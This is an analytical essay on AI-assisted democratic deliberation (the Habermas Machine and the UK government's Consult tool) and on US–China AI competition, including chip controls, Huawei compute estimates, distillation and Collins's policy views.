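Tessler and colleagues reply that the machine should be one part of a larger process that includes expert testimony. They add that people may endorse a statement as a fair record of a disagreement without accepting every word. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* suggests adding an AI system that answers factual questions from a balanced set of documents. But somebody would have to choose the documents, and the essay itself warns about "cooking the books".

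### Minorities, operators and larger groups

A consensus statement can include a minority's reasons and still reject its conclusion. In one example from Bakker and colleagues, two participants wanted to keep most speed limits unchanged and a third wanted to lower them because of pollution, fuel use and deaths. The model wrote that current limits were appropriate and that drivers needed to learn more about fuel and pollution.

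Tessler and colleagues tested for this problem by converting each text into numbers and measuring where it fell between "agree" and "disagree". Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average. Their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the versions revised after the critiques. That is encouraging, but the measure is rough and explained only about 41% of the variation in the positions people reported. Participants' own opinions also moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

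More seriously, an operator could ignore some people's opinions altogether. Bakker and colleagues tested this by leaving out one or two people's opinions without telling the group. Those people agreed with the resulting statements about half a point less on a seven-point scale, but thought them just as well written. So someone whose opinion the operator ignored might notice only a slightly disappointing result. The operator also chooses the question, the participants and the voting rule. Bakker and colleagues warn that someone could present a statement as unanimous when it was not, or use it to justify something the group never approved.

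One partial remedy is to show participants how the system predicts they would rank each statement and let them correct it. This would also help people whose rankings the reward model predicts poorly, such as those who don't write in standard English. Participants still couldn't tell whether the operator had tampered with the final count, so Wiblin's question about who checks the system would remain unanswered.

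An AI mediator's work is harder to check in larger groups. A modern model can take in 1,000 opinions at once, but no participant could easily tell whether it had invented some of them, and a statement that has to please 1,000 people may be bland. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* proposes dividing the group into 100 tables of ten. The AI would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters, and people could inspect the statements at every stage. But a minority of 10%, spread evenly, would have only one member at each table, and its views could be dropped in the first round, before its members discovered how many they were.

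### Consult and the British water review

The British government has used AI for the simpler task of sorting replies to public consultations. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) built a tool that runs every reply through a language model several times. DSIT's *Consult* explains that the model first judges whether each reply supports the proposal, then lists the themes, merges duplicates, and assigns each reply to the themes it mentions. Officials review the results and can change them.

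The largest published case is the Independent Water Commission's review of the water industry in England and Wales, which received more than 50,000 responses between February and April 2025. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. The government hopes the tool will eventually save officials 75,000 days of work a year, worth £20 million.

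The announcement also reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of human reviewers almost 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison is biased in Consult's favor because the tool had two chances to match a group. The F1 score is a fairer measure, since it is high only if the tool finds most of the themes a reviewer found and adds few others. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other. On this measure, Consult still did at least as well as the human reviewers, but the gap was much smaller.

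If the experts worked 22 hours in total, they had about 1.6 seconds per response and can't have read them all. The commission's staff did read stakeholders' submissions in detail. Replies from ordinary members of the public were therefore more likely than those from water companies or campaign groups to be read only by a machine. DSIT had already acknowledged legal concerns about ensuring that officials properly read and consider every response.

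The government says Consult helped speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. The Independent Water Commission's *Independent Commission for Water* says only that the responses "and other evidence" informed its recommendations, and neither source shows that the public's replies changed the outcome. The effect of the public's replies is also unclear in the tool's first live use, a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The results were to inform the contents of a bill that the Scottish Government had already announced. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* reports that human corrections in that consultation hardly changed the ranking of themes.

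Consult also does not help people deliberate. Respondents choose to take part, never meet, and don't hear each other's arguments. Consult makes traditional consultations much cheaper, so departments may hold more of them, but it does little to encourage the thoughtful public judgement Collins had in mind.

### Deference to the machine

Sorota worries most that people will let AI make their collective decisions. He argues that representative democracy has already trained citizens in a "paradigm of deference", in which they vote every few years and leave the rest to officials and experts. AI fits easily into this habit. An algorithm's recommendation becomes the default and then the rule, and the official who is supposed to check it forgets how. In the Netherlands, automated checks on welfare benefits led to false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families, a scandal that contributed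 to the government's resignation in 2021.

Better explanations would not satisfy him, because "a decision explained is still a decision imposed". He thinks that citizens want recognition as well as good results, and that a machine cannot give them recognition. The political scientist Hahrie Han and her co-author have a related complaint. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, published on Programmable Mutter, her co-author writes that many people in AI would prefer a democracy without the politics.

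Sorota praises two uses of AI in consultation, vTaiwan and the Habermas Machine, because they help people deliberate and leave the judgement to them. Collins tentatively suggested a further step, in which an automated system would learn what people want and then perhaps work out which policies would achieve it. Sorota's argument has more force against this step, because citizens would have little to do except describe their wishes.

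The Habermas Machine has a milder version of the problem, since its participants never talk to each other. Tessler and colleagues accept that participants miss the chance to build relationships, but people may also be more honest in private. In surveys afterwards, participants usually said they felt they had influenced the result, and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

Sorota wants people to be able to challenge and override automated decisions. In Consult, officials have that power, since they can edit anything it produces. It has no appeals process for the public, on the grounds that it makes no decisions. If it filed someone's reply under the wrong theme, that person would have to discover the mistake and then complain to the department running the consultation.

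## US–China competition in AI: Collins's views in 2023 and 2025, and events since

In Wiblin and Harris, Wiblin asked Collins whether the United States was in an AI arms race with China, and Collins replied that the answer partly depended on the definition. Some things did look like an arms race. The two countries were by far the largest producers of AI research and products, both were advancing quickly, and people in both argued that slowing down would mean losing to the other.

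In other ways, AI development did not resemble an arms race. Governments usually run arms races in secret, whereas private labs and universities did most AI research and published much of it. Most Western labs worried more about each other than about Chinese labs. The US and China also produced more joint AI research than any other two countries, and their joint output had grown faster since 2010 than almost any other pair's. Collins hoped this collaboration could become a basis for cooperation on safety and standards.

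Three years later, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) similarly describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The races can reinforce each other, since a lab that fears a domestic rival can point to China as a reason not to slow down. The American government has also become more involved, most visibly when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026.

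### Papers and models

Wiblin suggested that the race might not be very intense, because the US was years ahead, China was short of chips and top researchers, and Beijing was planning strict rules. Collins distrusted claims of a large American lead. China had published more AI papers than the US for several years, and four or five times as many counting papers in Chinese. The average Chinese paper was cited less, but China had overtaken the US in the most-cited 10%, 5% and, most recently, 1% of papers. Citations are only a rough guide to who has the best AI, because companies often don't publish their most valuable work.

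Western labs led in large language models. Collins thought Chinese labs could catch up quickly because so much research was public. Chinese labs also employed more engineers relative to scientists, which suited a period when progress depended on engineering problems such as spreading a huge model across many chips. The field might also move to a new approach that favoured China.

Later evidence mostly supports him. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) summarises Stanford's annual AI Index, in which the best American and Chinese models are 2.7% apart and China has 41% of top papers. The research group Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. These findings are compatible, because a small difference in scores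 can still take months to close.

In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it ranked third on an independent index, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose. Chinese labs can evidently stay close behind US labs, which is easier than leading.

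### Innovation and diffusion

Collins rejected the common idea that China can copy but not innovate. He cited the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who finds that China is relatively better at innovation and worse at diffusion, which is a major American strength. This reverses the stereotype people get from China's high-speed trains and solar panels. Collins added that observers in the 1800s said Americans were terrible at creating things but good at copying them.

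Suppose a new process raises a factory's output by 20%. The country that invents it raises its total factory output by only 2% if one factory in ten adopts it, while a country that copies it later gains 10% if half its factories do. Adoption is often slow because people have to reorganise their work. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned them around it, which could take decades.

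It is less clear that China will be slow to spread AI. The former Pentagon official Colin Kahl thinks Chinese companies could gain ground by selling slightly less advanced but cheaper AI around the world and building it into machines and factories (*The Myth of the AI Race*, Foreign Affairs, 2026). *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts monthly users of ByteDance's chatbot Doubao at 345 million. But many people can use a chatbot without their employers becoming more productive, so this figure doesn't refute Ding.

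Collins also objected to the belief that Chinese companies simply take orders from the state. Almost all large ones have a Communist Party committee, and they are closer to government than American firms. But they compete fiercely with each other, and Xi Jinping's crackdown on technology companies suggested that their aims had differed from the party's. He called Western reporting on China's social credit system "almost total nonsense", but acknowledged the country's repression, noting that China had for several years spent more on internal security than on defence.

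### Do weaker chips mainly cost more electricity?

Collins thought American chip controls might hold China back, and said he had come to appreciate how hard it is to make advanced chips. But he argued that lacking the best chips mainly means paying for more energy to do the same computation, and puts no absolute limit on what a country can do.

Collins cited as a precedent the 2015 US ban on Intel supplying Xeon processors to Chinese supercomputing centres. A year later China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which used about 41,000 Chinese-designed processors and became the fastest supercomputer in the world. Collins concluded that such restrictions raise an adversary's costs without making the project impossible. Wiblin added that a government could easily afford to pay ten times as much for what it considered its top priority.

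Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is a good example of what Collins meant. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, it delivers almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's comparable GB200 NVL72 but uses 4.1 times as much electricity. China can supply that electricity, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) identifies this as its advantage over the US. But the Huawei system also needs about five times as many chips. TaihuLight was a single machine, while AI companies need hundreds of thousands or millions of chips.

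Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, provides figures for a rough calculation. Cottier and Bye estimate its capacity from satellite pictures of its cooling equipment in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026). They measure capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the performance of a single Nvidia H100 chip. The amount of computing a country can do at once is the smaller of two quantities:

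- the number of chips × the performance of each chip
- the available power ÷ the power needed per unit of performance

Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Each is worth 0.76 of an H100, so together they provide about 689,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger has about 81,000 and, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, all the 910Cs would need about 1.4 gigawatts. In some months, China has added more than 90 gigawatts of clean generating capacity. Increasing the total computing power would take more chips, even if electricity were free.

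Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity, or roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Matching it would take about 450,000 of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips, or 1.5 million 910Cs, far more than Huawei had sold. A developer could run fewer chips for longer, but a job that took Colossus 2 three months would take Horinger three and a half years, and the developer's rivals would have made further progress by then.

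Most of the extra cost of using weak chips comes from buying and housing more of them, rather than from powering them. At an assumed price of five cents per kilowatt-hour, Horinger's computing equipment would use about $75 million of electricity a year, while Epoch AI estimates that the data centre cost $6.4 billion.

The estimate for Horinger is uncertain, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so Colossus 2 could be eight to 31 times as large. The calculation also leaves out Huawei's older chips and any Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled or rented. National figures show a similar pattern, however. Everlyn and colleagues count 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the US and just over 24 in China, about 43% as much. Kahl puts American firms' share of the world's AI compute at roughly 70% and Chinese firms' at about 10%, or one-seventh as much. The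 data-centre figures include ordinary servers, but China plainly has a much larger share of the buildings and power than of the chips.

In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. One cause is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

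Imports could change this much faster. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. But in November 2026 the administration moved to block China from using advanced American chips remotely, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the new rules include limits on sales to third-party data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and licence requirements for five more countries.

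### Distillation and theft

Chinese developers can also save computing power through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) and found that the practice had spread from universities into industry. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model.

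Distillation is legal and common, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had mattered too. The documents show that distillation is widespread, but they don't show how much of the progress it explains. Distillation does not remove the need for advanced chips, and the Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

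American companies borrow as well. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers are building products on open Chinese models. This differs from an ordinary arms race, where rivals don't share weapons.

Stealing a model's weights would give China more than distillation can. Wiblin worried in 2023 that the US might "win" by training a decisive model first, only for China to steal it, because hackers generally have the advantage over defenders. Collins called this a huge concern. But a stolen model still needs chips to run on, so theft would save China the cost of training without solving its chip shortage.

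### The AI Grand Bargain

Collins returned to these questions in *The AI Grand Bargain*, an essay written with Ben Buchanan, formerly the White House special adviser for AI, for the November/December 2025 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. Buchanan and Collins (2025) argue that private companies built America's lead with little government help, but that further progress needs things only government can provide or facilitate.

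The first is electricity. They cite an estimate by Anthropic that the US will need 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2028, which they compare to what Argentina uses. (It is closer to Argentina's total generating capacity, and its average use is less than half of that.) By then, data centres could use up to 12% of American electricity. The US added almost no net power from 2005 to 2020, and China now generates more than twice as much as the US. Buchanan and Collins want companies to pay for new power plants and government to speed up permits and grid connections. They fear that otherwise American firms will move critical data centres to places such as the Gulf, where a host government could switch them off.

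The essay discloses that Buchanan advises AI and cybersecurity companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic has an interest in easier access to power, which is a reason to check its estimate against others but does not make the estimate wrong.

The second need is talent, which Collins had raised in 2023. A Georgetown University study of research from 2010 to 2021 found that 70% of the top AI researchers in the US were born abroad. Buchanan and Collins criticise the Trump administration's $100,000 fee for H-1B skilled-worker visas, and warn that students who would once have stayed may go home, some to China.

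The third is security. They want government to share intelligence about hacking attempts, help vet foreign staff and advise on protecting model weights. They also worry about the algorithmic tricks that let companies get more from each chip, which would be especially valuable to China. Their main example is a Google engineer charged in March 2024 with passing AI chip designs to China. The case shows interest in American AI secrets, but it did not involve a model's weights.

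In return, companies would help officials understand AI and help the armed forces and intelligence agencies use it. Buchanan and Collins call the lack of such integration a persistent American weakness. They point out that Britain and France invented the tank, but Germany was the first to master its use. This is Ding's argument applied to armies. It is consistent with his view that the US is good at diffusion, because a country's businesses can adopt technology faster than its defence ministry does.

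Their model for this cooperation is a national security memorandum that Biden signed in October 2024, when both men worked in the White House. It told agencies to use AI more and set limits to prevent human rights abuses, domestic surveillance and other unethical uses. Trump had not repealed it when they wrote, but they say he had made little progress on its provisions and had removed some of the experts needed to carry it out. These limits matter because a state that works closely with the best AI labs gains the kind of power that worried Collins in 2023. A presidential memorandum is weak protection, since the next president can withdraw it.

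The essay ends by comparing AI to American railways in the 1800s, which private companies mostly planned and built while government arranged permits and set safety rules on track gauges, air brakes and couplings. The comparison supports stronger regulation than Buchanan and Collins propose. Congress made air brakes and automatic couplers compulsory in 1893, after decades of deaths and injuries, whereas the essay relies mainly on voluntary testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Buchanan and Collins accept that government would have to consider sweeping rules if a single user could cause a catastrophe, even if those rules slowed innovation.

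### What changed between 2023 and 2025

Much of the 2025 essay repeats points from the interview. In both, Collins wants better understanding between officials and labs, more foreign talent, and trusted testing of models. He also takes Chinese competition seriously in both and never treats the American lead as permanent.

The essay uses harsher language about China than Collins did in 2023, when he emphasised research collaboration and warned against seeing China as a single actor. The essay does not mention that collaboration, and says Beijing has gained an edge by "fusing its AI industry with its national security apparatus". It cites the Defense Department's description of companies such as Tencent as pillars of this policy. The two accounts emphasise very different things, but both can be true, because a company can compete fiercely at home and also serve the army.

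Collins's assessment of chips also changed. In 2023 he had described China's chip problem mainly as a higher energy bill, but by 2025 he called it the country's "one devastating disadvantage", which is closer to what the Horinger figures show. He now saw electricity as a problem for the United States. He had once said that AI only partly resembled an arms race, but he and Buchanan now wrote that losing the lead to China would cause "tremendous global harm", partly because autocracies might set the world's technical standards.

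### Did rivalry keep AI policy bipartisan?

In 2023 a listener asked whether AI would become a partisan issue in the US. Collins wanted to say no, but he had not expected vaccines to become partisan, and they had. He gave one reason for hope, which he called "somewhat depressing", that competition with China was among the few subjects the parties agreed on.

That agreement has lasted better in rhetoric than in policy. Export controls on chips began under Trump and expanded under Biden, but Buchanan and Collins complain that Trump's second administration began dismantling them after industry lobbied heavily. They say energy, another possible area of agreement, "fell prey to politics". By November 2026 the administration was tightening chip rules again, and House Democrats were seeking records about a chip-diversion case in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules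 as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

Politicians and companies have used rivalry with China to argue for very different policies. Biden used it to support chip controls and clean energy, while Lawfare describes it as the centre of the Trump administration's case for deregulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have used it to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. In 2023, Collins suggested that people could present AI safety to policymakers as a contest America should win. He was right that China would hold both parties' attention, but this did not lead them to agree on what to do.

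### Other answers to the competition

Kahl disputes the idea that one country will win. The US and China are competing in frontier models, computing infrastructure, global standards, and physical systems such as robots, and a lead in one does not guarantee a lead in the rest. He expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with the US ahead in advanced AI services and China stronger in cheap, widely used technology. Most of the grand bargain would still make sense then, because American firms would still need power and secure networks. The assumption that keeping the lead in the best models will also bring influence over how other countries use AI would be harder to defend.

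Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen go further in *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. They argue for restraint, a strategy of avoiding military commitments abroad and building economic strength at home. On this view, a gap with China matters only if it is large enough to threaten the American homeland, which nuclear weapons already protect. They agree with Buchanan and Collins about domestic investment, energy and openness to foreign talent. But they are wary of using trade restrictions against China, which controls 98% of the world's gallium supply, processes 90% of its rare earths and has already shown that it can retaliate.

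Restraint would avoid some damaging confrontations, but nuclear deterrence works best against an attacker everyone can identify. It offers much less protection against a cyberattack of uncertain origin, or against a private group that uses AI to make a pathogen.

In *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Christina Knight and Scott Singer are mainly concerned with such groups. They argue that someone could use AI to engineer a pathogen or attack a power grid from anywhere, so neither country benefits from a race in which either one's models could cause a catastrophe. Kimi K3 strengthens their case because anyone can download it, and American rules for American labs do nothing to stop its misuse.

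Buchanan and Collins acknowledge the same dangers but look to American companies and officials to manage them. They also argue that a larger American lead would reduce some risks, such as authoritarian states using AI to reshape the global order. The two approaches mostly address different threats, because a lead is much less useful against a terrorist with a Chinese model, and cooperation does little to stop a government from stealing weights.

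A formal treaty may not be necessary. In June 2026, Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms-control agreement. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), by the China specialist Matt Sheehan, instead recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest but vital. Collins had hoped for something similar in 2023. He thought that even without an agreement, a dangerous race would be easier to avoid if each country chose to impose some rules on its own companies. China was already regulating AI, partly to control political speech and partly out of concerns about reliability that Western governments shared.
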